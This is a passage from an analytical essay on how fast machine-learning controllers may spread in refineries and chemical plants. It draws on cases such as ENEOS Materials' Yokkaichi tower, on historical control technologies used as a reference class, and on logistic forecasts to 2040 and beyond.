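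1. The engineers built a simulator of the tower, and the algorithm learned there, where a bad move could not spoil any product.
2. They compared its behaviour with plant data, including periods when something had gone wrong. If they could not explain an action, or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.
3. For six months the system ran in advisory mode. Operators reviewed its proposed valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS.
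4. On 17 January 2022 the team let the controller set the valves itself. It ran for 35 days, or 840 hours, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification.

Operators were nervous during those 35 days. A member of the plant's staff recalled several phone calls asking whether it was all right to stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways the operators had not thought of. On the paper machine described earlier, similar surprise could have led an operator to switch MPC off. At Yokkaichi, operators had had six months of review to learn how the controller behaved before it acted alone.

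The safeguards resemble Google's. Rules written by engineers limit what the controller can do, and the DCS's alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe actions) stay active. Operators can stop the controller and return to ordinary DCS control. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), an article by staff of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, describes the learned controller as running on a separate computer above the DCS, so the controller chooses the valve positions but the DCS still delivers the commands.

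After the 35 days, the plant shut down for planned maintenance, then continued the trial for about a year, through seasonal temperature differences of about 40°C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the shutdown required changes to the controller. Its 2023 announcement says the same model could still be used after the plant was modified, while the later interview page describes a modified, more stable version that began work in April 2022. Both can be true if the engineers improved a model that still worked. This matters because repeated engineering work after plant changes is one of the main costs of keeping MPC in service.

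The reported 40% steam saving is relative to the steam previously used to hold the liquid level, according to a footnote to the 2023 announcement. If that was half of the tower's steam, the saving on the whole tower would be 20%. The comparison is also with manual operation, so it does not show how much better the learned controller is than a working PID or MPC controller.

Most accounts of the project come through its supplier, Yokogawa, which published the staff interviews and sponsored the Control Global article. ENEOS Materials' *スマート保安官民協議会 高圧ガス保安部会 進捗報告* (2024), a progress report to a Japanese public-private council on industrial safety, is a more independent record. The company reported that it had introduced AI control in its butadiene plant in January 2022 and that the system was in continuous operation in February 2023. It had also started a second project and was preparing the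 training data.

Two years after closing the loop, the company had one such controller and was in the early stages of developing another. Its staff hoped to extend the method to polymerization, the next stage of rubber production, but expected that to be difficult. By 2026, according to Sakura, the tower had run under AI control for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without problems caused by the model.

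Sakura also said the team chose that tower because "we did not want to replace PID or APC where they already work well". APC, or advanced process control, usually means MPC. The learned controller took over a job that people had been doing by hand, so its success is evidence that machine learning can fill gaps in automation. It is much weaker evidence about whether plants will replace controllers that already work, as happened with relays, analog panels and aircraft cables.

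### Other plants

ENEOS Corporation, the oil refiner that bought JSR's rubber business, has put two more units under AI control with a different partner, the Japanese software company Preferred Networks. ENEOS (2023) reports continuous operation of a butadiene extraction unit at its Kawasaki refinery since January 2023. ENEOS (2024) reports continuous autonomous operation of a crude oil distillation unit at the same refinery since January 2024. This project is separate from the earlier one, though both involve butadiene and a company called ENEOS.

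The crude unit is harder to control than the Yokkaichi tower. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists 24 key factors to control and 930 sensors to monitor, and Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation of crude oil* (2024) reports that the system adjusts 13 valves at once. ENEOS describes the results as more economical, stable and efficient than manual operation. The partners began developing such systems in 2018, so the first unit took about five years, and the second followed a year later. Preferred Networks has announced plans to extend the systems to other ENEOS refineries and later sell them to other companies.

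Machine learning has been deployed in power generation, but the evidence that it runs in closed loop is weaker. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists a system on four gas turbines that reduces nitrogen oxide emissions and the need for seasonal retuning, and another, DeepThermal, at four large coal-fired plants in China. Plants can run such systems in advisory mode, so these are only possible closed-loop cases. The review also mentions a reinforcement-learning system for cooling the network sites of the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS.

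Vendors report other cases with less detail. In the refining magazine PTQ (2026), a consultant at the software company Imubit describes a neural-network optimizer that raised a reactor's yield by about 1.9% over the life of its catalyst. Imubit's controllers start in advisory mode before they close the loop, as the one at Yokkaichi did. appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that a neural-network controller at an unnamed plant cut manual operation from 20 days to less than one. Neither result provides a count of installations for a forecast.

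### How much of industry this could be

The table lists the cases with the clearest evidence of closed-loop operation.

| Installation | What the model changes | Closed loop | Extent | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network MPC | Mostly setpoints | 1990s | 49 applications by 1999 | Vendors |
| Google data centres | Cooling equipment settings | By August 2018 | Several sites | Google |
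| Two commercial cooling plants | Setpoints and on-off choices | Reported in 2022 | Two trials | Google, DeepMind and Trane |
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | Two valves | January 2022 | One tower | Operator and supplier |
| ENEOS, Kawasaki | – | January 2023 | One butadiene unit | Operator and developer |
| ENEOS, Kawasaki | 13 valves | January 2024 | One crude oil unit | Operator, developer and trade press |

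The table is a minimum, since learned control may also be in use in cement, power grids and aviation, which have no rows. It also mixes trials with routine use and does not show which systems have since stopped. Google's figures date from 2018, while learned control was reported to be still in use at the Yokkaichi tower in 2026. Plants often turned off MPC controllers, so some of the systems in the table may no longer be running.

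Academic research also suggests that adoption is at an early stage. In *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries*, Paz Ramos and Busboom (2025) found that most implementations were still confined to simulation, even though they had selected studies that showed meaningful industrial applications. Counting published papers would therefore greatly overstate the number of working controllers.

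Surveys that report shares have tended not to measure the share of plants using learned control. In 2021 Yokogawa, which sells AI systems for process optimization, surveyed 534 decision makers at 390 manufacturing companies, and 42% expected such AI to have a significant impact on industrial autonomy within three years. That figure measures expectations, not use. A Japanese government summary, METI's *民のアクションプラン進捗および横断課題のとりまとめ* (2024), scored companies' progress on making their plants "smart" and found less progress on the more advanced tasks. Its most advanced category combines automatic operation with fault prediction and inspection, so the score doesn't show how many plants use learned control.

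Without a direct measurement, the scale can only be estimated roughly. Suppose the world has 500 working installations, far more than the table names, each at a different process plant and each adjusting ten valves or setpoints. Suppose also that there are 10,000 process plants, each with 1,000 control loops, a figure within Desborough and Miller's range. Machine learning would then be in 5% of plants but would adjust only 0.05% of loops. Even with ten times as many installations, the share of loops would stay below 1%. The share of plants is much less certain, but a few per cent is a reasonable guess for late 2026.

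The share would be larger if the denominator included only loops that existing methods handle badly. *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations*, a conference abstract by van der Bijl from Yokogawa's American company, cites expert estimates that more than 65% of process control loops underperform and up to 30% run in manual mode. If 300 of a plant's 1,000 loops ran in manual, a controller with two valves, like the one at Yokkaichi, would cover about 0.7% of those 300. But the abstract doesn't name the experts or cite a survey, and many of the underperforming or manual loops may need a repaired valve or better PID tuning more than machine learning.

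## Whether the five technologies are a fair reference class for machine learning

Using the five technologies to predict how fast machine learning will spread is reference class forecasting, an idea that goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People who plan a project usually take the inside view, reasoning from details such as its steps, staff and suppliers, and their estimates tend to be too optimistic. The outside view sets most of those details aside and looks at how similar projects turned out.

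*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a procedure for forecasting large projects that is based on this idea. The American Planning Association endorsed the procedure in 2005. Suppose a city expects a tram line to cost $1 billion. The forecaster collects the records of 50 finished tram lines and finds that half ran at least 30% over budget and a fifth ran at least 60% over. A budget of $1.3 billion then has a 50% chance of being enough, and a budget of $1.6 billion has an 80% chance. The procedure corrects for optimism and for planners who deliberately skew their figures to win approval.

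The tram forecast works because there are many finished lines with recorded costs, and a new tram line clearly belongs with the old ones. There are only five control technologies, and only fly-by-wire has a measured date for passing the halfway point.

It is also unclear which reference class machine learning belongs in. The learned controller at Yokkaichi is a control technology, an AI tool, a software add-on and a subsidized first project, and each of those classes may spread at a different typical speed. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, in which the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it. Most treat it as a fault in theories that define probability as a frequency, but Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that rival theories, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief, have versions of it. If he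 is right, forecasters can't avoid the problem by relying on judgement instead of the historical record.

### Control methods that stalled

All five technologies succeeded, which is partly why records of them exist. They can show how long a successful control technology takes to spread, but a forecaster also needs to know how often such technologies fail. Two failures mentioned earlier are LQG control, which process plants ignored, and the central computer that ran every loop, which the DCS displaced. Expert systems, fuzzy logic and self-tuning adaptive control should be considered alongside them because, like machine learning, they were meant to provide good control where a fixed formula works badly.

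An expert system applies if-then rules that programmers collect from skilled people. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins surveyed British users in the 1980s for the Alvey Directorate, which ran a government computing programme. One group of users had only two to five systems in operation, mostly built by tiny teams with modest goals, and some well-known names in the field had not yet put one into business use. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins still expected the national total to rise sharply within a year. Their survey covered business software in general, so it is weak evidence about control. A separate count found 177 applications of "intelligent" systems in five heavy industries, but it combined process control with scheduling, fault diagnosis and design.

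Fuzzy logic lets control rules overlap. A cement kiln at 1,470°C might count as "normal" to degree 0.3 and "slightly hot" to degree 0.7. If the rules leave the fuel unchanged for a normal kiln and cut it by 4% for a slightly hot one, the controller takes the weighted average and cuts the fuel by 2.8%. From 1985, one cement plant ran its kiln and cooler with fuzzy expert systems, and their developers reported gains of 4% to 5% in productivity and energy savings. Model-based control later spread to more than 300 installations in the cement industry. One method can stall while another automates similar work, and this could happen to learned control too.

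A self-tuning controller estimates how the process responds while it is running and changes its own constants to match. This requires the process to vary. If a tank's level barely changes for a week, the measurements contain almost no information about the valve's effect, so the estimate can drift and the controller may react badly to the next disturbance. A more limited version did spread, in which an engineer typically starts the tuning and checks the result, and the constants then stay fixed. According to Craig and colleagues, all the major vendors of process control platforms supply software that can tune PID loops automatically.

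The 2018 survey of IFAC's industry committee allows a rough comparison. In it, 18% of respondents rated the current impact of adaptive control as high and 38% rated it low or nil. For "intelligent control", a label that usually covers expert systems, fuzzy logic and neural networks, the figures were 24% and 38%. For MPC they were 62% and 11%. Respondents from the process industries rated adaptive control lower, at 9% and 50%. These ratings are opinions about importance, and Samad and colleagues mention successful uses of advanced control that companies never publicized. Even so, the low ratings make wide adoption seem unlikely.

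Neural networks are usually classed as intelligent control, so machine learning has probably already had one disappointing generation in control. Even so, 59% of the committee expected intelligent control to have a high impact in future. The outlook in the British survey of expert systems had also been hopeful.

These ten control methods are not a random sample, and many others must have failed too early to leave a record, so we cannot conclude from them that half of all control methods succeed.

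### Shared causes and unfinished curves

The PLC, the DCS, MPC and the digital parts of SCADA all became practical as computing got cheaper. Fly-by-wire needs computers too, but NASA flew a digital system 16 years before the A320 entered service, so the price of computers probably did not cause the delay.

If one cause drove four of the cases, they count as fewer than four independent pieces of evidence. A set of n cases with an average pairwise correlation of ρ gives about as much information about the mean as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent cases. With five cases and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5/3, or about 1.7. The 0.5 is a guess because five cases are too few to estimate the correlation, but any substantial correlation leaves very little independent evidence. The technologies also affected each other directly. For example, plants run MPC on top of a DCS, so slow conversion to the DCS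 probably held back MPC.

Cheaper hardware may not speed the adoption of machine learning in the same way. A plant can usually already afford the computer needed to run a trained neural network. Most of the remaining cost is the engineering work of building, testing and maintaining the model. Cheaper engineering could speed the spread of learned control, as the microprocessor did for the DCS.

Technologies that have not reached half adoption distort the average time to reach it. Microprocessor relays still made up less than half of relays after 33 years. Leaving them out makes the class look faster than it was, and so does counting their time as 33 years. The median is less affected, because calculating it requires knowing only that their time lies above it.

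The upper limits for the five technologies were 15 years for the DCS, 19 for the PLC (if its ceiling was about a third of plants), 29 for fly-by-wire, 36 for MPC and 40 for SCADA. The median is 29. Expert systems, fuzzy logic and adaptive control apparently never reached half of the plants that their developers hoped for. Counting each of them as "longer than 40 years" raises the median to between 36 and 40. The limits use different units, so the exact median means little, but including the stalled methods clearly makes the class slower.

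### The same owners, plants and rules

The best reason to use the record anyway is that the people deciding about machine learning are largely those who decided about the older technologies, or their successors. A refinery considering a learned controller has the same kind of equipment, the same managers approving changes and the same liability for a fire as when it considered MPC. Samad and colleagues note that industry rarely designs systems from scratch, and that aircraft, process plants and power equipment can run for decades. They list aerospace, medical devices, cars, food and drugs among the industries where new controllers may need elaborate certification. They attribute the survival of PID loops in airliners at least partly to certification.

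Similar owners have adopted control technologies at very different speeds, though, as process plants did with central computers and then the DCS. The record therefore gives us reason to expect plant owners to be cautious, but it doesn't show which of those two speeds to expect.

### The argument that safety slows adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI in general will be adopted slowly. They separate the invention of an AI method from the building of products, the decision to adopt them and the wider spread of their use. They argue that a method can improve suddenly, but the later stages depend on people and organizations and take decades.

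Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence for high-stakes uses is a list of about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. They attribute much of the lag to safety, because it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every situation. For example, a tool from the medical software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so a doctor had often spotted the problem before the tool did.

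Plant records can cause a similar error. Operators open a cooling valve when a reactor gets hot, so the records link open valves with high temperatures. A model that treated this link as causal would close the valve to cool the reactor. Engineers avoid the error by deliberately moving the valve in a test, as they do for MPC, but testing takes time and reduces production.

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero improved in hours, but cars took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand each round of driving and learning. They extend this argument to tasks where errors have serious consequences and simulation is difficult. But control processes are not always difficult to simulate. At Yokkaichi, the algorithm learned in a simulator, where its mistakes did no harm,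 though it then spent six months in advisory mode. Their argument is stronger for processes that nobody can simulate well.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospital having decided to adopt it. It also objects that AI may come to need far less data, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months.

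The first objection is weak for closed-loop control. A doctor can open a chatbot on a phone, but an engineer cannot connect one to a valve without access to the DCS and, normally, the plant's permission. Bold adopters also don't necessarily get the rest to follow. Airbus introduced fly-by-wire in 1988, and jets without it still made 41% of flights in 2025. AI Futures Project itself acknowledges more barriers in industry, especially where factories need retrofitting, but expects AI to help overcome them. The point about data is stronger, because a controller that learned from less plant data would need less testing.

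In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that having access to a tool is different from using it. They cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. That is far below the 76% in the other survey, which evidently asked about something different. Vendors' totals of MPC installations likewise show access rather than use. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI comes to improve itself.

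The blogger oliviahelens correctly argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that gradual impacts would not make AI continuous with past technologies. But the comparison with older control technologies depends more on the plants and their owners than on the nature of AI, so it can hold even if AI is unlike anything before it. It would weaken if AI changed how plants design, test and approve controllers.

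### Why machine learning might spread faster

Many plants already have the sensors, networks and digital controllers that a learned optimizer needs. This advantage is limited, since MPC was also software added to existing systems and still spread slowly. But MPC started in 1973, before anyone could buy a DCS, and had to wait for plants to convert. Machine learning can skip that wait in plants that have already converted. The advantage is smaller in cars and aircraft, because processors built into equipment are often several generations behind those in desktop computers, according to Samad and colleagues.

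General AI tools have also spread quickly. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that electricity took around four decades to reach 70% of American homes and telephones took about six, while newer household technologies generally took less time. But a person can try a chatbot in a minute and ignore a bad answer, so these tools are better evidence about advisory mode, where a person also checks the output, than about closed-loop control. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that even firms, which adopted AI quickly at first, had modest plans for further adoption. On net, only 4% expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years.

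The newest argument is that AI now does engineering work itself. Anthropic reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that, with the company Theorem, it used its model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. A test runs a program on some inputs, while a proof covers every input within stated limits. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude turned existing tests into precise mathematical statements and proved them, and a separate program checked the proofs.

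According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs show that the programs will not crash on inputs under 64 megabytes, within a model of the processor and operating system. A proof that a controller's software never crashes would be valuable, but the software could still choose the wrong valve position. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that someone must first specify how a program should behave. For a plant, that specification has to include the physical process.

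On the water tank, engineers could put a simple guard between a learned controller and the valve.

1. The guard closes the valve whenever the level reaches 2.5 metres, whatever the learned controller commands.
2. The inflow can raise the level by at most 0.05 metres a minute, and the valve takes at most two minutes to close.
3. The level can therefore rise by at most another 0.1 metres, to 2.6 metres, so a tank with a rim at 3 metres cannot overflow.

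The proof holds for any learned controller because it doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its commands. It no longer applies if the level sensor sticks or a new pump fills the tank faster than assumed. AI could write and check many such proofs, but someone still has to find out whether the assumptions are true of the plant.

### Faster code, slower releases

Software development gives an early measure of how much AI speeds up a whole chain of work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers recorded 180% more code changes, worked on 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases of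 finished software.

Their explanation is that people still have to review and release what AI writes, and that extra code is a poor substitute for this work. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, at 0.25. With equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, one stage of the work then follows

Y = [½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³]^(−1/3)

where Y is output, X is the AI-assisted work and H is the human work that follows it, all equal to 1 before AI arrives. If X rises to 2.8, which is 180% more, Y rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited X would raise Y to just 1.26, the cube root of 2.

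A control project has similar bottlenecks. Suppose an MPC project takes six months, three at a desk and three in the plant for testing, training and approval. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, the project still takes 3.3 months.

Such savings could affect the number of plants that adopt more than the speed of each project. In the earlier example, a $300,000 controller on a small unit took five years to pay back. At half the cost it would take two and a half, and many more units would be worth fitting with one. AI could also help with upkeep, where the shortage of skilled engineers has hurt MPC most.

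The study did not cover companies' internal software, and Demirer and colleagues caution that the estimates may not apply to other fields. The bottleneck may also be easing, since autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10%, while all three generations together raised them by about three times as much.

### Verification and drift

Engineers can read the few constants of a PID loop and predict what it will do. A neural network may have thousands or millions, so much of the evidence that it works has to come from running it. If a controller runs for T hours without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/T per hour with 95% confidence. The first 840 hours at Yokkaichi therefore supported a rate below one failure in 280 hours. Four years of nearly continuous running, about 35,000 hours, would support a rate below one in roughly 11,700. Regulators expected the chance of a total loss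 of the A320's electronic controls to be one in a billion per flight hour.

The calculation also assumes that neither the controller nor the plant changes. Changes in the plant can make a learned model wrong, but retraining it produces a different controller with little track record of its own. Self-tuning controllers raised a similar difficulty because they changed while they ran.

A fixed guard like the one on the tank reduces this problem, since its proof still holds after retraining. This kind of guard works where the process has a safe state, such as a closed valve. An airliner in flight cannot stop, so a guard would have to keep it flying, which is much harder to prove.

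The need to verify learned behaviour is a stronger reason than drift to expect machine learning to spread more slowly than MPC. Verification adds a delay that MPC mostly avoided, especially for controllers that drive valves directly. MPC's models also become less accurate with age, and the uptime surveys and abandoned controllers already reflect this.

### The nearest match for each use

These arguments apply to some uses of machine learning more than others, so a forecaster will do better to match each use with its own precedent than to average all five technologies. The matches below are judgements about what the owner has to buy, learn and get approved.

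| Use of machine learning | Nearest match | What they have in common | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing setpoints in a refinery, chemical plant or large cooling system | MPC | Software above existing loops, with models that age | Much of the digital equipment is already in place |
| Driving valves that people adjust by hand | The first process computers | Custom projects on a few loops, with ordinary control as backup | Computers are far cheaper and more reliable |
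| Control that a manufacturer builds into its machines | PLC | The buyer gets it with the machine and needs few new skills | One learned design has to work at many sites |
| Protecting or reconnecting parts of the grid | Microprocessor relays | The device acts alone, and faults are rare | Learned behaviour is harder to test in advance |
| Flying an airliner | Fly-by-wire | Approval for each type, usually with a new aircraft | Regulators can check fixed rules more easily than learned ones |
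| Replacing PID loops that already work | Self-tuning adaptive control | A small gain over a cheap, familiar rival | AI may cut the engineering cost |

The second row is the hardest to use. Process computers spread slowly for 16 years until the DCS arrived. ENEOS's projects, each developed for its own unit, look more like the early computers than the DCS. The clearest sign of a change would be a learned controller that a plant's own staff could install and maintain without the developer's researchers, as electricians did with the PLC.

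## A worked forecast for machine learning in control

This forecast asks whether at least 10% of the world's refineries, petrochemical plants and chemical plants will be running a learned controller at the end of 2040. That leaves less room for argument than asking whether machine learning will have "transformed process control" by then. A surveyor needs four rules to answer the forecast question.

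1. A controller counts if a neural network, or software trained by reinforcement learning, chooses its setpoints.
2. It must change the setpoints itself, with no person approving each change.
3. It must have run this way for at least half of the past twelve months.
4. The surveyor must draw at least 1,000 plants at random from a full list.

The first two rules exclude ordinary MPC and advisory software. The third excludes controllers that operators have switched off, and the fourth defines the denominator. The question is about plants because nobody surveys individual control loops.

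### Four uses and their precedents

| Use | Nearest precedent | What happened to the precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to operators | Refinery computers of the 1970s, most of them advisory | In about a quarter of American refineries after 18 years |
| Setpoint optimization | MPC | In nearly all refineries within 36 years, less common elsewhere |
| Direct regulatory control | Direct digital control, in which a central computer drove the valves, from 1962 | Spread slowly for 13 years, then lost out to the DCS |
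| Protection | Microprocessor relays | About two-fifths of relays after 33 years |

Setpoint optimization comes first here, because it is the only closed-loop use with enough installations to support a calculation.

### Two starting dates

Badgwell and Qin date Pavilion's neural-network controller to 1997. Google announced direct machine-learning control of its data-centre cooling in 2018. MPC took at most 36 years to reach nearly all refineries. If learned controllers take as long, they will reach nearly all refineries by 2033 counting from 1997, or by 2054 counting from 2018.

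The current market helps to choose between the 1997 and 2018 clocks. On the 1997 clock, learned control should now be where MPC was in 2002, with more than 4,600 applications. The largest count any vendor publishes is in Imubit's *Customers and results*, which lists over 100 closed-loop controllers and more than seven years of use in production. The 1997 clock is therefore wrong, or it describes a first wave that faded. On the 2018 clock, learned control should now be where MPC was in 1981, when its developers had described fewer than ten finished applications, so it is ahead of schedule.

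The later start date is the better choice, but it favors machine learning because it excludes a failure in the 1990s. The calculations below start from the present share instead, which avoids having to choose a start date but still requires choosing a growth rate.

### Growth in counts

In the late 1990s the number of MPC applications doubled about every four years. A tenfold rise takes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 years at that pace. If learned controllers run in 1% of plants at the end of 2026 and spread as fast, they would reach 10% in 2040.

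Imubit's own counts are a poor check on that pace because they are rounded minimums. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Imubit launches closed loop AI optimization solution powered by reinforcement learning* (2024) gave the total as more than 90 in September 2024. A rise from 90 to 100 in a little over two years means a doubling time of about 14 years, but "over 100" could also mean 150, which would make the doubling time three years.

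A market estimate gives a steadier figure. In *The Evolution of Process Optimization and Control Technology* (Buenemann), an Imubit marketing manager reports that ARC Advisory Group valued the market for closed-loop AI optimization at $60 million in 2024 and expected it to grow 20% to 25% a year. At that rate, revenue would double every 3.1 to 3.8 years and grow tenfold in 10 to 13 years. That is close to MPC's late-1990s pace, although rising prices can also increase revenue.

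### Growth in shares

Exponential growth has to slow as fewer plants are left to adopt, so I use a logistic curve to estimate when the share will reach 50%. The forecast starts from a share of 1% at the end of 2026, which is 100 plants if the world has 10,000. The share could be a few per cent if every installation counted, announced or not, but the third rule excludes those that have stopped. With a ceiling of 100%, going from 1% to 10% takes 0.55 times the 10–90 time, and going from 1% to 50% takes 1.05 times it.

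In the fast case, the 10–90 time is 13 years, which corresponds to MPC applications doubling about every two years, as they did between 1973 and 1995. In the slow case, it is 30 years, the figure for MPC vendors that answered both surveys in the 1990s. The central case is 25 years, which corresponds to a doubling every four years. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others at their central values.

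| Assumption changed | 10% of plants | 50% of plants |
|---|---|---|
| None (1% start, 25 years, 100% ceiling) | 2040 | 2053 |
| 10–90 time of 13 years | 2034 | 2040 |
| 10–90 time of 30 years | 2043 | 2058 |
| Starting share of 3% | 2034 | 2046 |
| Starting share of 0.3% | 2047 | 2060 |
| Ceiling of 60% | 2041 | 2059 |
| Ceiling of 30% | 2042 | Never |

The starting share affects the 10% date most, shifting it by 13 years. The low estimate of 0.3% assumes 100 plants out of 30,000 process plants worldwide, and the high estimate of 3% assumes 300 out of 10,000. Historical curves can't narrow that range, but a decent survey could. The ceiling matters most for the 50% date, because adoption never reaches 50% if the ceiling is below that. Adoption speed matters next most, shifting the date by 18 years.

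Errors in the starting share and the pace can also shift the forecast in the same direction. A 3% start with the fast pace gives 10% adoption in 2030 and 50% in 2037, while a 0.3% start with the slow pace gives 2051 and 2066. Before any adjustment, the forecast therefore spans 21 years for 10% adoption and 29 years for 50%.

### Adjusting for what is different this time

The adjustment for existing digital controllers is zero. Plants already have the controllers that a learned optimizer needs, but the 25-year pace comes from the late 1990s, when many plants had already converted to a DCS. Shortening the forecast would therefore count the same advantage twice.

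The forecast should also account for AI that does engineering work. The best measurement of its effect comes from software, where AI tools raised the number of code changes by 180% but finished releases by only 30%. If control engineers likewise complete 30% more projects a year, the adoption curve becomes 30% steeper and the 10–90 time falls from 25 years to 19. AI has improved quickly and may raise output by more than this, but plant tests and approvals would still take time.

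The ceiling on adoption should be 60% rather than 100%, because small units may never earn enough to justify a controller that needs upkeep. The 60% figure is a judgement between the PLC's plateau at a third of factories and MPC's near-complete spread in refineries. Some evidence supports a higher figure. Buenemann reports ARC's finding that small and medium-sized processors are embracing AI optimization more than the largest companies, partly because small refiners often lack the staff to run conventional advanced control.

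Building trust in a learned controller takes time, so the forecast adds 18 months to each date. This matches Yokkaichi, where the controller spent six months in advisory mode and then about a year on trial. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes similar obstacles at a factory's energy system. The learned controller ran stably there, but engineers had restricted it to discrete setpoints to keep it stable, which limited how much it could save. The plant also started each trial in a different state, which made it hard to compare the learned controller with the rules it would replace, and managers have good reason to wait when they can't see a clear saving.

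| Step | 10% of plants | 50% of plants |
|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 2040 | 2053 |
| Steepness up 30% | 2037 | 2047 |
| Ceiling cut to 60% | 2037 | 2051 |
| 18 months added for trust | 2039 | 2053 |

The adjustments nearly cancel, but they could easily not have, because three of the four sizes are judgements. A forecaster who thinks AI will double the pace of projects would use 100% instead of 30%.

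All of these dates assume that learned control keeps spreading. A forecaster in 1999 who applied MPC's doubling time to the 49 neural-network controllers then in use would have predicted about 5,300 by 2026. Nobody has counted the true number, but Imubit, which describes its installed base as the largest in the industry, reports only "over 100". Learned control could stall again. If there is a 70% chance that it keeps spreading, and a little under a 60% chance that it then reaches 10% by the end of 2040, since the central date falls in 2039, the overall probability of reaching 10% by then is about 40%.

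### The other three uses

Machine learning may already be used to advise control-room operators in more than 10% of plants. In Deloitte's *AI in manufacturing*, 42% of surveyed manufacturers report using machine learning or deep learning, but this includes any purpose, from quality inspection to logistics. No survey separately measures its use for advising operators, so whether or when that use passed 10% is unknown.

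For direct regulatory control, the forecast starts from an assumed ten plants, or 0.1%, where learned controllers move valves. They reach 10% of plants in about 2053 if the 10–90 time is 25 years, and in about 2040 if it is 13 years. Both dates are probably optimistic, given how direct digital control fared.

Machine learning in protection has no growth rate, because there are no known installations. If a regulator or certifier approved the first learned protection function in 2030 and the technology spread as fast as the microprocessor relay did, it would reach two-fifths of protection devices in about 2063. Engineers may instead prefer to keep protection simple and use it to guard learned controllers, in which case the share would stay near zero.

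### Scoring the published forecasts

Most published forecasts of AI in industrial control come from companies that sell it, or from analysts who have vendors as customers. They are still useful if they are well constructed. Four tests cover most of what can go wrong: whether an outsider could check on a stated date if the predicted event had happened, whether the forecast has a known denominator, whether its starting value comes from a count rather than opinion, and whether it concerns closed-loop control.

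Yokogawa's *The Outlook for the Shift to Industrial Autonomy* (2020) reports a survey of more than 500 decision-makers in the process industries, conducted by the research firm Omdia in mid-2020. It defines six levels, from manual control to completely autonomous operations that include the supply chain. Yokogawa summarizes the answers for the top level as 1% of companies in 2020, with 19% expected by 2023 and 64% by 2030. On a logistic curve, the first three years imply a 10–90 time of about 4 years, faster than any of the earlier control technologies. In 2023, Yokogawa presented a learned controller on two valves of one tower as a world first, which seems inconsistent with a fifth of companies running whole plants autonomously by then.

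A later survey gives a figure close to the forecast but doesn't confirm it, because both rely on executives rating their own companies. A smooth curve through Yokogawa's figures gives about 36% for 2026. Schneider Electric, another automation company, commissioned a survey of 400 energy and chemical executives that year, and Gear Technology India's *Manufacturing Automation* gives the "fully autonomous" share as 31% worldwide, 25% in Europe and 8% in Britain. The agreement shows that executives describe their plants generously or understand "autonomous" loosely, and neither survey measures how many controllers are running.

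Control Global's *Energy, chemicals industries race to fully automate* reports that companies in the same survey rated themselves 3.52 out of 5 on average, with a target of 4.02 for 2030. Schneider Electric divided these ratings by five to get "70% autonomy" now and 80% in 2030, but the percentages are not shares of anything. If the scale starts at 1, the same ratings convert to 63% and 76%. A rating of 3.52 lies between systems that control specific scenarios and alert people to surprises, and systems that run alone in some scenarios but need people for repairs. Soyka (2026), in *Global Autonomous Adoption*, reports a Schneider Electric executive's claim that companies could become fully autonomous by 2030 with technology that already exists, but the companies' own target for that year is below full autonomy.

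The research firm Gartner's forecast is more modest. Bassetti Group's *Gartner Manufacturing Predicts* quotes the firm as saying that semi-autonomous AI agents will orchestrate 10% of key production, quality and maintenance use cases by 2030, up from 2%. From the end of 2025 to the end of 2030, that implies a 10–90 time of 13 years, the same as MPC's fast early pace. But people keep the final approval, so the forecast covers advice to operators rather than closed-loop control.

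| Forecast | Checkable event and date | Known denominator | Start from counting | Closed loop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's market growth, 2024 | No end date | Yes | Yes, sales | Yes | 3 |
| Yokogawa, 2020 | Yes | No, respondents only | No | Yes | 2 |
| Schneider Electric, 2026 | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |
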